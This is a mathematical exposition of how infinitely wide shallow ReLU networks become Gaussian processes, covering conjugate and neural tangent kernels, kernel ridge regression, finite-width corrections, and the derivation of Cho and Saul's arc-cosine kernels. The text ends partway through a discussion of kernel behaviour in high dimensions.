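# Conjugate and neural tangent kernels of infinitely wide shallow networks, and the arc-cosine kernels behind ReLU networks

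## Background: shallow networks, kernels and Gaussian processes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, and training searches for parameter values that make the function fit a set of examples. The simplest nonlinear case is the shallow network, which has a single layer of computing units between input and output. Even this network is hard to analyse, because its output depends nonlinearly on its parameters and there is generally no formula for the parameter values that training reaches.

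Shallow networks are much easier to analyze when the hidden layer is very wide. As the width goes to infinity, a network with random parameters becomes a Gaussian process, a kind of random function that statisticians have long understood. Training the network by gradient descent (repeated small parameter changes in the direction that reduces the error fastest) becomes a regression problem with an exact solution. Each description depends on a kernel, a function of two inputs. For the most common activation functions, the kernels have short closed formulas, known as the arc-cosine kernels.

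### The shallow network

Let the input x be a list of d numbers. A hidden unit multiplies x by a list of d weights w_j, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. The usual choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with m hidden units adds up their outputs, each multiplied by an output weight a_j:

f(x) = sqrt(2/m) × [ a_1 ReLU(w_1·x + beta b_1) + … + a_m ReLU(w_m·x + beta b_m) ]

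The number m is the width. Each unit has d input weights, one output weight a_j and one constant b_j, so the network has m(d + 2) parameters. For example, a network of width 1,000 on ten-dimensional inputs has 12,000 parameters. At the random start, before training, every a_j and every entry of every w_j takes an independent random value from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Different draws give different functions, so an untrained network is a random function.

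The constants b_j are the bias terms. A ReLU unit is zero on one side of a hyperplane and grows linearly on the other, and its bias term shifts that hyperplane away from the origin. Without bias terms, every hyperplane passes through the origin, so doubling x doubles f(x), and f(0) stays 0 throughout training.

The bias scale beta is a multiplier that stays fixed during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) to balance the bias terms with the ordinary weights, because the width factor greatly reduces the weights' influence during training. They used beta = 0.1 in their experiments. Setting beta = 0 gives the bias-free network. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) draws the starting values of the b_j from the standard normal distribution, like the other parameters, while the shallow-network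 formula in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) assumes that the b_j start at zero. With normal starting values, a network with bias terms is a bias-free network on the lifted input (x, beta), which has one more coordinate, because w_j·x + beta b_j is the inner product of (w_j, b_j) with (x, beta).

The factor sqrt(2/m) keeps the typical size of the output the same at any width. In the bias-free network at random initialization, w_j·x is normal with mean zero and variance |x|². The ReLU sets its negative values to zero, which halves the mean square to |x|²/2. Multiplying by a_j gives a term with mean zero and variance |x|²/2. The sum of m such independent terms has variance m|x|²/2, which grows with the width. Scaling the sum by sqrt(2/m) multiplies its variance by 2/m, giving |x|².

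Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, write the bias-free network in this form. They note that practitioners often build the factor into the initial variance of the output weights instead, and that this gives the same predictions. Lee and colleagues add that the two versions train identically only if the learning rate (the size of the gradient-descent steps) is adjusted for the width.

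### Kernels and ridge regression

Linear regression has an exact solution because the prediction is linear in the unknown weights. It need not be linear in the input. Replace x with a list of features φ(x), keep the prediction linear in the weights, and the same algebra applies. For a single number x, the features φ(x) = (1, x, x²) give the model f(x) = c_0 + c_1 x + c_2 x², which covers every quadratic. The kernel of this feature map is the inner product of the features of two inputs:

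k(x, x') = φ(x)·φ(x') = 1 + x x' + x² x'²

A kernel is a symmetric function k of two inputs such that, for any inputs x_1, …, x_n and any real numbers c_1, …, c_n, the double sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) is never negative. An inner product of features φ satisfies this condition because the double sum is the squared length of c_1 φ(x_1) + … + c_n φ(x_n). Conversely, every kernel is the inner product of some features, possibly infinitely many. Kernels are useful because a simple formula can give the inner product of infinitely many features. For example, exp(−(x − x')²) is easy to evaluate, but no finite list of features reproduces it.

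Now suppose there are n training examples with inputs x_1, …, x_n and targets y_1, …, y_n. Kernel ridge regression looks for the weights c that minimise

the sum over i of (c·φ(x_i) − y_i)² + ridge × |c|²

where the ridge is a positive constant that penalises large weights. With infinitely many features this looks hopeless, but a short argument makes it finite. Split c into a combination of the training features φ(x_1), …, φ(x_n) and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The remainder changes no prediction at any training point and only adds to |c|², so the best c has no remainder. The solution therefore has the form α_1 k(x, x_1) + … + α_n k(x, x_n), with n unknown numbers. Minimising over them gives α = (K + ridge I)^-1 y, and hence the prediction

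f(x) = k(x, X) (K + ridge I)^-1 y

Here X stands for the training inputs, y for the column of targets, and I for the identity matrix. K is the kernel matrix, the n-by-n table of values k(x_i, x_j), and the row k(x, X) holds the kernel values between the new input x and each training input. The formula uses the features only through the kernel, which Petersen and Zech (2025), in their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, call the kernel trick. Petersen and Zech sum the squared errors, as above, while Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, average them, so a penalty λ in the second notation corresponds to a ridge of nλ in the first.

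Two training points are enough to see the formula at work. Let the target be 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and use the quadratic kernel above. Then k(0, 0) = 1, k(0, 1) = 1 and k(1, 1) = 3, so K has rows (1, 1) and (1, 3). With a ridge of zero, α = K^-1 y = (−1/2, 1/2), and the prediction is

f(x) = −1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (1 + x + x²) = (x + x²)/2

This curve passes through both points and predicts 3 at x = 2. With a ridge of 1, the matrix K + I has rows (2, 1) and (1, 4), α becomes (−1/7, 2/7), and the prediction is (1 + 2x + 2x²)/7. The fitted values are 0.14 and 0.71 instead of 0 and 1, and the prediction at x = 2 falls from 3 to 1.86. The ridge makes the weights smaller and the fit to the training points less accurate.

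### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a random function F whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of those values has a normal distribution. Its mean at each input and its covariance determine it completely. For the networks considered here the mean is zero, so the covariance k(x, x') is the average of F(x)F(x') over all draws of F. The covariance is always a kernel, because the double sum in the definition of a kernel is the variance of c_1 F(x_1) + … + c_n F(x_n), and a variance cannot be negative. Conversely, every kernel is the covariance of some Gaussian process.

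Let g_0, g_1 and g_2 be independent standard normal random variables, and let F(x) = g_0 + g_1 x + g_2 x². The average of F(x)F(x') is 1 + x x' + x² x'², which is the quadratic kernel above.

Suppose we draw such a random quadratic and observe that F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1. The first value gives g_0 = 0, and the second then gives g_1 + g_2 = 1. By symmetry, g_1 and g_2 each have average 1/2, so the average of all the random quadratics that agree with the data is (x + x²)/2. This average is the posterior mean, our best guess for the rest of the curve, and it is exactly the function that kernel regression gave without a ridge.

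The agreement holds for every kernel. To guess F(x) from the known values F(x_1), …, F(x_n), choose the weighted sum of them with the smallest average squared error. That error is k(x, x) − 2 w·k(x, X) + w·Kw for weights w, and it is smallest at w = K^-1 k(X, x), where k(X, x) is the row k(x, X) written as a column. What is left over after this guess has zero covariance with the known values. For jointly Gaussian quantities, zero covariance means independence, so no further use of the data could improve the guess. Putting in the observed targets gives k(x, X) K^-1 y. If each target also contains independent normal noise of variance σ², then the covariance matrix of the targets is K + σ² I, and the posterior mean becomes

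k(x, X) (K + σ² I)^-1 y

which is the ridge regression formula with the ridge equal to the noise variance. George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba established the equivalence in 1970, and Kanagawa and colleagues give a modern account of why it holds.

The Gaussian process also gives an error bar, which ridge regression alone does not. Without noise, the posterior variance at x is k(x, x) − k(x, X) K^-1 k(X, x), which depends on the training inputs but not on their targets. In the example, the variance is 0 at both training points and 2 at x = 2, so the prediction of 3 there has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

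### The function space of a kernel and its norm

Kernel regression can only return functions in the kernel's function space, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains every weighted sum c_1 k(x, x_1) + … + c_n k(x, x_n), for any choice of centres x_i, together with the limits of such sums. Each function in it has a norm, and kernel regression favours functions with smaller norms. In terms of features, the norm is the length of the shortest weight vector that produces the function.

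For the quadratic kernel, the space is the set of polynomials of degree at most 2, and the squared norm of c_0 + c_1 x + c_2 x² is c_0² + c_1² + c_2². A cubic lies outside the space, so regression with this kernel cannot fit one everywhere, however much data is used. Infinitely many functions in the space pass through the two training points, including f(x) = x and f(x) = x², which each have squared norm 1. The regression solution (x + x²)/2 has squared norm 1/2, the smallest possible. In general, as the ridge shrinks to zero, the kernel regression solution converges to the function of smallest norm among those that fit the data exactly.

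With infinitely many features the norm measures roughness as well as size. Kanagawa and colleagues illustrate this with the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x'|/h) on an interval, where h sets the length scale. A function has finite norm under this kernel when its square and the square of its slope both have finite integrals, and the squared norm matches the sum of the two integrals up to constant factors. A function that wiggles quickly has a large norm, and one with a jump has no finite norm at all. Smoother kernels penalise fast variation more heavily. For any kernel, a bound ties the norm to how fast a function can change:

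|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ norm of f × sqrt( k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2 k(x, x') )

The square root is the distance between the features of the two inputs, so a function of small norm takes similar values at inputs whose features are close.

Functions drawn from a Gaussian process can lie outside the function space of its own kernel. The random quadratic lies inside the space, and its squared norm is g_0² + g_1² + g_2², which averages 3. Each additional independent feature adds 1 to that average, so with infinitely many features the squared norm is infinite. With probability one, a draw is then rougher than any function in the space, although the posterior mean still belongs to the space.

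### The two questions for an infinitely wide network

One infinite-width limit describes the random functions that the network computes at initialization, before training. With the hidden weights and biases held fixed, the network is a linear model with features sqrt(2/m) ReLU(w_j·x + beta b_j) and standard normal weights a_j, like the random quadratic. At finite width, the features and their kernel vary from one initialization to the next. As m grows, the kernel converges to a fixed limit, called the conjugate kernel, and by a central limit argument the network becomes a Gaussian process with this kernel as its covariance. Many papers call it the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, and *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) treats the two names as synonyms.

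Gradient descent changes the hidden weights as well as the output weights, so the relevant features for training are the derivatives of f(x) with respect to all the parameters. The inner product of these derivatives at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In a wide enough network, with the scaling above, each parameter moves only slightly during training and the NTK stays nearly constant. Training then amounts to kernel regression with the NTK. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, contrasts this kernel regime, also known as lazy training, with a different infinite-width limit in which the network learns features.

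Changing the kernel changes the answer. On the two training points above, the kernel 1 + x x' gives the straight line f(x) = x and predicts 2 at x = 2, where the quadratic kernel predicted 3. The conjugate kernel and the NTK differ in the same way. If K now denotes the conjugate kernel and Θ the NTK, Lee and colleagues give the two mean predictions for noise-free data as

random network, conditioned on the data: K(x, X) K(X, X)^-1 y

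trained network, averaged over random starts: Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)^-1 y

The two generally disagree, and Lee and colleagues show that the functions reached by gradient descent are generally not draws from the posterior of any probabilistic model. They agree if training adjusts only the output weights. The hidden units then keep their random values, the NTK reduces to the conjugate kernel, and gradient descent on a wide network ends, on average, at the Gaussian process posterior mean.

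## Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

The output of a random shallow network is a sum with one term for each hidden unit. The terms are independent because each unit has its own random weights, so by the central limit theorem the sum approaches a normal distribution as the number of units grows. A Gaussian process also requires the outputs at any finite set of inputs to be jointly normal. The proof therefore covers a single input first, and then several at once.

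### The proof for one hidden layer

Fix an input x and write u_j = w_j·x + beta b_j for the number that enters hidden unit j. The output is

f(x) = sqrt(2/m) × (T_1 + … + T_m), where T_j = a_j ReLU(u_j)

Each T_j depends only on unit j's own parameters a_j, w_j and b_j, so the T_j are independent and have the same distribution. Each has mean zero and variance (|x|² + beta²)/2, by the calculation that set the factor sqrt(2/m), with the lifted input (x, beta) in place of x. Since this variance is finite, the central limit theorem implies that f(x) converges to a normal variable with mean zero and variance |x|² + beta² as m grows.

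Now take p inputs x_1, …, x_p. The outputs at these inputs depend on each other, because every input passes through the same hidden units. Choose any constants c_1, …, c_p and collect the terms unit by unit:

c_1 f(x_1) + … + c_p f(x_p) = sqrt(2/m) × the sum over j of a_j [ c_1 ReLU(w_j·x_1 + beta b_j) + … + c_p ReLU(w_j·x_p + beta b_j) ]

The bracket for unit j again involves only that unit's weights, so the right-hand side is another sum of independent, identically distributed terms with mean zero and finite variance, and it too converges to a normal variable. Since this holds for every choice of constants, every weighted sum of the outputs has a normal limit, and the Cramér–Wold theorem implies that the outputs converge jointly to a Gaussian vector. Der and Lee (2005) prove the limit through weighted sums like these in *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, while Matthews, Rowland and colleagues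 (2018) apply a multivariate central limit theorem directly in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*. The limits for different sets of inputs agree wherever the sets overlap, so by Kolmogorov's extension theorem a single random function has all of them as its joint distributions.

There is a shorter proof when the output weights are normal, as they are here. With the hidden weights fixed, the network is linear in the a_j, so its outputs are exactly Gaussian at any width, with covariance

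K_m(x, x') = (2/m) × the sum over j of ReLU(w_j·x + beta b_j) ReLU(w_j·x' + beta b_j)

This is an average over m independent units, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed value. A finite-width network is therefore a mixture of Gaussian processes with slightly different kernels, and the differences vanish as the width grows.

### The conjugate kernel

The limiting covariance is the conjugate kernel K. To find it, multiply f(x) by f(x') and average. The product has m² terms, one for each pair of units. A pair of different units contributes nothing, because its two output weights are independent with mean zero. The m remaining terms are equal, and the factor 2/m leaves

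K(x, x') = 2 × the average of ReLU(u) ReLU(u'), where u = w·x + beta b and u' = w·x' + beta b

The conjugate kernel is therefore the expected product of the two activations, up to the constant 2. The calculation holds at any width, so a network with three hidden units has exactly the same mean and covariance as the Gaussian process and differs only in the shape of its distribution.

The pair (u, u') is jointly normal with variances |x|² + beta² and |x'|² + beta² and covariance x·x' + beta². These three numbers determine the kernel, whatever the input dimension. For ReLU units the average has a closed form, the arc-cosine kernel of degree 1, but some values can be found without it. For unit inputs and no bias terms, the kernel is 1 at x' = x. At x' = −x it is 0, because u' = −u and one of the two activations is always zero. At perpendicular inputs, u and u' are independent and each activation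 has mean 1/sqrt(2π), so the kernel is 2/(2π) = 1/π, or about 0.32. Perpendicular inputs therefore have correlated outputs. The conjugate kernel of a ReLU network is never negative, because a ReLU never returns a negative number.

The same derivation works for any other activation with a finite mean square under the normal distribution of u. The output weights can have any distribution with mean zero and variance 1 without changing the kernel. Changing the distribution of the hidden weights still gives a Gaussian process, but generally one with a different kernel. This is because w·x is a sum of d terms, where d is the fixed input dimension, so the central limit theorem does not make it normal.

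### From Neal's proof to deep networks

Radford Neal established the limit in the mid-1990s, while working on Bayesian neural networks. In the Bayesian approach, the initial distribution of the weights is a prior that describes which functions are plausible before any data arrive. The data then reweight this prior. In his 2022 talk *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal explains why he wanted large networks. A network with only a few hidden units is seldom a reasonable model, since the function to be learned is rarely a sum of a few S-shaped curves. Fitting a large network by maximum likelihood overfits badly, but averaging over a sensible prior should avoid this. Neal therefore needed to know what prior over functions a very large network implies.

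His argument showed that the limit is a Gaussian process without giving a formula for the covariance. Williams (1997), in *Computing with infinite networks*, supplied formulas for two kinds of hidden unit. One computes the error function, an S-shaped curve close to tanh. With standard normal weights and the lifted inputs z = (x, beta) and z' = (x', beta), the expected product of two such activations is

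(2/π) × arcsin( 2 z·z' / sqrt( (1 + 2|z|²)(1 + 2|z'|²) ) )

For long inputs at an angle θ to each other, this is close to 1 − 2θ/π, which falls to −1 when they point in opposite directions. Williams explains that the value can be negative because most units are then near +1 at one of the two points and near −1 at the other. A ReLU unit's output is never negative, so its kernel isn't either. The formulas gave exact predictions from infinite networks in time proportional to n³. The only alternative was a long random simulation over the weights of a finite network.

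The extension to several hidden layers came two decades later. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, let the first layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on. Each layer then receives exact Gaussian processes as its inputs, and the one-layer argument applies again. If K is the kernel entering a layer, the next kernel is

σ_b² + σ_w² × the average of φ(u) φ(u'), where (u, u') is normal with covariance given by K

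Here φ is the activation, and σ_w² and σ_b² are the variances of the weights (before the width scaling) and of the bias terms.

In a real network all the layers have finite width at once, which complicates the proof. The units of the second layer all take the same random first layer as input, so they are not independent, and the ordinary central limit theorem does not cover them. Matthews and colleagues proved the limit with all widths growing together, possibly at different rates. Their proof requires an activation that grows at most linearly, which is true of the ReLU but not of an exponential.

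### The gap at finite width

The mean and covariance of f(x) at finite width already equal those of the limiting Gaussian process, and the third moment is zero because the output weights are distributed symmetrically around zero. The fourth moment is therefore the first that can depend on the width. It is measured by the excess kurtosis, which is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, minus 3. The excess kurtosis is zero for a normal variable and positive for one with heavier tails.

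Take a unit input and no bias terms. Then u_j is standard normal, ReLU(u_j)² has mean 1/2, and ReLU(u_j)⁴ has mean 3/2, half the fourth moment of a standard normal variable. The fourth moment of a_j is 3. Each term T_j therefore has variance 1/2 and fourth moment 3 × 3/2 = 9/2, and its excess kurtosis is (9/2)/(1/4) − 3 = 15. Adding m independent copies divides excess kurtosis by m, and rescaling the sum does not change it, so

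excess kurtosis of f(x) = 15/m

At width 10 this is 1.5, which is substantial, and at width 1,000 it is 0.015. The effect on rare events is larger than these figures suggest. By the standard corrections to the central limit theorem, an output more than three standard deviations from zero is about 35% more likely at width 100 than under the normal distribution, and about 4% more likely at width 1,000. The constant 15 is large in large part because the output weights are normal. If each a_j were +1 or −1 with equal probability, the same calculation would give 3/m.

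At finite width, f(x) has heavy tails because it is a mixture of normals. With the hidden weights fixed, f(x) is normal with variance K_m(x, x). This variance is random, with mean 1 and variance 5/m, so at width 1,000 it typically lies within about 7% of 1. If the network has two outputs, they have the same random variance, so their squares have covariance 5/m. In the infinite-width limit the two outputs become independent, although they use the same hidden units.

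Kurtosis compares only one moment. Recent theorems bound the distance between the whole distributions, often the Wasserstein distance, which is the typical gap between draws from the two distributions when the draws are paired as closely as possible. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) proves a bound of order 1/m for a shallow ReLU network with Gaussian weights at a single input, for suitable weight and bias variances, consistent with the 15/m above. For general weights with enough finite moments, and Gaussian bias terms, the bound has order 1/sqrt(m). This rate cannot be improved without further assumptions, because asymmetric output weights give a ReLU network's output a skewness of order 1/sqrt(m). *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito, 2026) also proves a 1/sqrt(m) rate for one hidden layer and needs only finite third moments for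 the output weights, but it requires a smooth activation, which excludes the ReLU. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) proves the 1/sqrt(m) rate for a large class of architectures with Gaussian weights, including recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights.

All of these bounds apply to a fixed, finite set of inputs, and they can weaken as the set grows. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) gives a bound of order sqrt(n/m) for polynomial activations on regular grids of n inputs, which is informative only if the number of hidden units m exceeds n.

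Agreement on finite sets also leaves out properties that involve infinitely many inputs, such as the maximum of f over a region. For example, suppose a function is zero except for a spike of height 1 and width 1/m at a random place. As m grows, its values at any fixed finite set of inputs converge to zero, but its maximum is always 1. Matthews and colleagues point out that the proof by finite sets does not exclude such behaviour. In 2021 Boris Hanin and, separately, Daniele Bracale and colleagues proved that wide networks do converge as whole functions, without giving a rate.

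The known rates of convergence for whole functions depend heavily on the activation. For one hidden layer of width m with a polynomial activation, Wiederhold and colleagues prove a rate of 1/sqrt(m) for the largest gap between the network and its Gaussian process over a closed, bounded set of inputs. Such a network is itself a polynomial of limited degree, so bounding the gap on a fine enough grid bounds it everywhere. Their method does not extend directly to the ReLU, whose kernel has no such finite description. Among the earlier results they collect, the one that covers the ReLU holds for inputs on a sphere and gives the rate m^(−q), with q just below 1/(8d − 2). At d = 10 the exponent is about 1/78, so halving the bound would take a network at least 2^78 times as wide. The true gap may shrink much faster, since the slow rate is a limitation of the proof. Convergence of whole functions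 is therefore established for ReLU networks, but there is no practically useful estimate of its speed.

### When the limit is not Gaussian

The central limit theorem needs each term to have a finite variance. This condition fails if the output weights have a Cauchy distribution, because its tails are too heavy. The sum of m Cauchy weights typically has size proportional to m, while the sum of m normal weights typically has size proportional to sqrt(m). With the factor sqrt(2/m), the output would therefore grow without limit as m increases. To converge to a nonzero limit, it needs a factor proportional to 1/m, and that limit is not normal.

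The reason is that a few units dominate. The largest of m Cauchy weights is of size about m, comparable with the whole sum. Neal notes that under Gaussian weights the hidden units are "individually of no importance", since each one's contribution vanishes in the limit. Under heavy-tailed weights, some units still have a significant effect however wide the network is, so individual units can represent features of the data.

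Der and Lee work out the limit for output weights drawn from symmetric stable distributions, which have an index α with 0 < α ≤ 2. The normal distribution is the case α = 2, the Cauchy distribution is the case α = 1, and every index below 2 gives infinite variance. With the scaling m^(−1/α), the network converges to a stable process, in which every weighted sum of outputs has a stable distribution of index α. For step-function units, normal output weights give functions that locally resemble Brownian motion, which is continuous, while Cauchy output weights give functions with sudden jumps, each caused by a single unit with a very large weight.

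Such processes are much harder to use, because a covariance function no longer describes them and the exact formulas for prediction are lost. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) quotes Neal's 1996 remark that he knew of "no simple way to characterize" these distributions over functions. In his later talk, Neal still saw no feasible way to do inference directly from the limit and concluded that actual networks might be useful after all.

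Finite variance does not guarantee a Gaussian limit if the units differ. In an example from Der and Lee, the output weight of unit j is ±2^(−j) with equal probability, and the hidden units return only ±1. The first unit then accounts for half of the possible range, and the output at any input converges to a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. Williams points out that if all the output weights share a random variance, the central limit theorem no longer applies because the units are not independent. The output is then a Gaussian process multiplied by a random scale, which remains random however wide the network is.

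### Two procedures that the conjugate kernel describes

In the wide limit, Bayesian inference over all the weights, hidden and output, is exactly Gaussian process regression with the conjugate kernel. Williams gives the argument for targets equal to the network's outputs plus independent normal noise of variance σ². The probability of the data then depends on the weights only through the training outputs f(x_1), …, f(x_n), so the joint prior distribution of f(x) and these outputs is enough to predict f(x). In the wide limit this distribution is Gaussian with covariance K, which gives the usual Gaussian process posterior. Taking the limit is valid because, with noise, the probability of the data is a bounded and continuous function of the outputs.

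Finite Bayesian networks often come close to this limit. In experiments with a single input, Williams found that a network usually needed hundreds of hidden units to predict about as well as the Gaussian process, although ten were sometimes enough. Matthews and colleagues ran long simulations to sample the weights of finite Bayesian networks with more than one hidden layer, then compared the networks' predictions with those of the matching Gaussian process. The predictions agreed closely on five of the six datasets, which were all small because the simulations take a lot of computation. Whether networks trained by gradient descent resemble Bayesian samples is a separate empirical question.

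The second procedure draws the hidden weights at random, holds them fixed and trains only the output weights by gradient descent. Let f_0 be the network at the start. The model is linear in the output weights, and each gradient step changes them only along the feature vectors of the training inputs. Training on squared error from noise-free data therefore ends, in the wide limit, at

f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X) K^-1 (y − f_0(X))

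Rearranging gives

f(x) = K(x, X) K^-1 y + [ f_0(x) − K(x, X) K^-1 f_0(X) ]

The first term is the posterior mean. The bracket is the error in predicting f_0(x) from the values of f_0 at the training inputs. It is Gaussian with mean zero, and its covariance is the posterior covariance. Each trained network is therefore a random sample from the posterior. Lee, Xiao and colleagues call this method "sample-then-optimize". *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* uses it to choose which computationally demanding simulation to run next. At each step, the algorithm retrains a network from a new random initialization and treats the result as an approximate posterior sample.

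Training all the weights by gradient descent gives a different answer, as a small example shows. A bias-free network has one training input x_1 with target 1 and a perpendicular test input x_2, both of length 1. The conjugate kernel has K(x_1, x_1) = 1 and K(x_1, x_2) = 1/π. Noise-free Bayesian inference and training only the output layer both predict 1/π ≈ 0.32 at x_2, with variance 1 − 1/π² ≈ 0.90.

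When the hidden weights train as well, the correction to f_0 uses the neural tangent kernel Θ instead of K. The gradients with respect to the hidden weights add 1 to the kernel at (x_1, x_1) and nothing at (x_1, x_2), because the inputs are perpendicular. So Θ(x_1, x_1) = 2 and Θ(x_1, x_2) = 1/π, and the average prediction at x_2 is 1/(2π), or 0.16. The variance over random starts, from the formula of Lee, Xiao and colleagues, is 0.92, compared with 0.90 for the conjugate kernel and 1.95 for a Gaussian process with covariance Θ. It differs from both because f_0 varies according to K while training corrects it according to Θ. The trained network's distribution matches the conjugate kernel's when Θ is a constant multiple of K, as it is for a network with no bias terms and an identity activation.

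Bayesian inference over all the weights agrees with training only the output layer, not with training all the weights. This is because Bayesian predictions depend only on the prior distribution over functions, whereas gradient descent also depends on how fast each parameter moves. If the hidden weights train at r times the learning rate of the output weights, the kernel at (x_1, x_1) in the example becomes 1 + r, and the average prediction at x_2 becomes 1/(π(1 + r)). This prediction falls from 0.32 at r = 0 to 0.16 at r = 1 and tends to zero as r grows, while the Bayesian prediction stays at 0.32 because it does not depend on r.

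## The arc-cosine kernels and how they are derived

The conjugate kernel of a shallow ReLU network is twice the expected product of two activations. It depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, and in 2009 Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, published the exact formula. They wanted kernels that imitate large neural networks but work in ordinary kernel methods, and they solved the problem for a whole family of activations, max(0, z)^q with q = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The starting point is an average over random weights:

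k_q(x, x') = 2 × the average of step(w·x) step(w·x') (w·x)^q (w·x')^q

Here w has independent standard normal entries, and step(z) is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. Degree q = 0 corresponds to a layer of step units and q = 1 to a layer of ReLU units. The conjugate kernel K of the bias-free network is therefore k_1(x, x'). With bias terms, K is k_1 evaluated at the lifted inputs.

### From d dimensions to a plane

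The vector w has d random entries, but the average involves only the two numbers w·x and w·x'. Rotate the coordinates so that x points along the first axis and x' lies in the plane of the first two axes, at an angle θ from x. A rotation does not change the distribution of w, so its entries are still independent standard normals, and

w·x = |x| w_1

w·x' = |x'| (w_1 cos θ + w_2 sin θ)

The other d − 2 entries of w drop out. The lengths are positive, so they do not affect the steps, and they come out of the average as powers:

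k_q(x, x') = |x|^q |x'|^q κ_q(u), where u = cos θ

The function κ_q gives the kernel for inputs of length 1. Computing it requires only an average over a random point (w_1, w_2) in the plane. In polar coordinates, this point has length r and direction φ, where φ is uniform over the circle and independent of r, and r² has mean 2.

### Degree 0

For step units the product is 1 when both inputs lie on the positive side of the hyperplane w·z = 0, and 0 otherwise. This hyperplane cuts the plane of the two inputs in a line with a uniformly random direction, and the line passes between x and x' for a fraction θ/π of directions. A random hyperplane therefore separates the inputs with probability θ/π. When it does not, both inputs are on the positive side half of the time. The average is (1 − θ/π)/2, and the factor 2 gives

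κ_0 = 1 − θ/π

When the inputs are 60 degrees apart, for example, a third of the hyperplanes separate them. A third of the step units are therefore on for exactly one input, a third for both and a third for neither. The family takes its name from the step-unit case, because θ = arccos(u).

The degree-0 kernel κ_0 also follows from Williams's older kernel for error-function units. For inputs with large norm, Williams's kernel approaches 1 − 2θ/π because the units return nearly ±1. A step unit equals (1 + s)/2, where s is the sign of its input, and substituting this into the average gives κ_0.

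### Degree 1

For ReLU units of unit-length inputs, the product is r² cos φ cos(φ − θ) when the direction φ is within 90 degrees of both inputs, and zero otherwise. These directions run from θ − π/2 to π/2, an arc of width π − θ. Since r² has mean 2 and is independent of φ,

κ_1 = 2 × 2 × (1/2π) × the integral of cos φ cos(φ − θ) over that arc

The product of cosines equals [cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)]/2. The constant term contributes (π − θ) cos θ / 2 to the integral, and the other term contributes sin θ / 2. Multiplying by 2/π gives

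k_1(x, x') = (1/π) |x| |x'| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

At 90 degrees this is |x| |x'| / π, which agrees with the value 1/π for perpendicular unit inputs in the previous section.

### Higher degrees

Cho and Saul use a change of variables that handles every degree at once. They reduce the average to a one-dimensional integral, solve it for q = 0, and obtain the other degrees by differentiating with respect to cos θ. The result is

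κ_q = ((−1)^q / π) (sin θ)^(2q+1) [ (1/sin θ) d/dθ ]^q ( (π − θ)/sin θ )

where the square bracket means "differentiate, then divide by sin θ", repeated q times. For q = 2 it gives

κ_2 = (1/π) [ 3 sin θ cos θ + (π − θ)(1 + 2 cos² θ) ]

A simpler rule links neighbouring degrees. For two jointly normal numbers, the derivative of the expected product of activations with respect to their covariance is the expected product of the activations' derivatives. The derivative of max(0, z)^q is q max(0, z)^(q−1), so

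dκ_q/du = q² κ_(q−1)

Each kernel is zero at u = −1, so integrating κ_0 from −1 to u gives κ_1, and integrating 4κ_1 gives κ_2. Han, Zandieh and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations*, use a similar relation to find the kernel of an activation's derivative from the kernel of the activation alone. The case q = 1 matters for gradient descent because the gradients of a ReLU network contain step functions.

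### Values and behaviour at small angles

The table gives the kernels for inputs of length 1, with the ordinary inner product cos θ for comparison. The degree-2 kernel κ_2 equals 3 at θ = 0, so its column shows κ_2/3.

| Angle | cos θ | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2, divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.609 | 0.471 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.167 |
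| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three kernels fall steadily from their maximum to zero, but their shapes near the maximum differ. At small angles, κ_0 = 1 − θ/π has a sharp peak, while κ_1 is approximately 1 − θ²/2 + θ³/(3π), which is rounded at the top and first differs from cos θ in the cubic term.

This affects how far apart the features of two nearby inputs are. For inputs of length 1, the distance between their features is sqrt(2 − 2κ_q) for degrees 0 and 1. Two inputs separated by an angle of 1° are 0.017 apart, and so are their degree-1 features, but their degree-0 features are 0.105 apart, six times as far. A function of norm 1 can therefore change by up to 0.105 between these inputs under the step kernel, but by only 0.017 under the ReLU kernel. *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (Cho and Saul, 2011) describes the same contrast geometrically.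 The degree-1 feature map preserves the lengths of small steps, so the surface it produces is intrinsically flat, like a rolled-up sheet of paper. The degree-0 features do not form a smooth surface. The shape of the peak also determines how fast the kernels' eigenvalues decay.

In high dimensions most pairs of inputs are far from the peak. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.03, and near u = 0 the kernels are

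κ_0 ≈ 1/2 + u/π

κ_1 ≈ 1/π + u/2 + u²/(2π)

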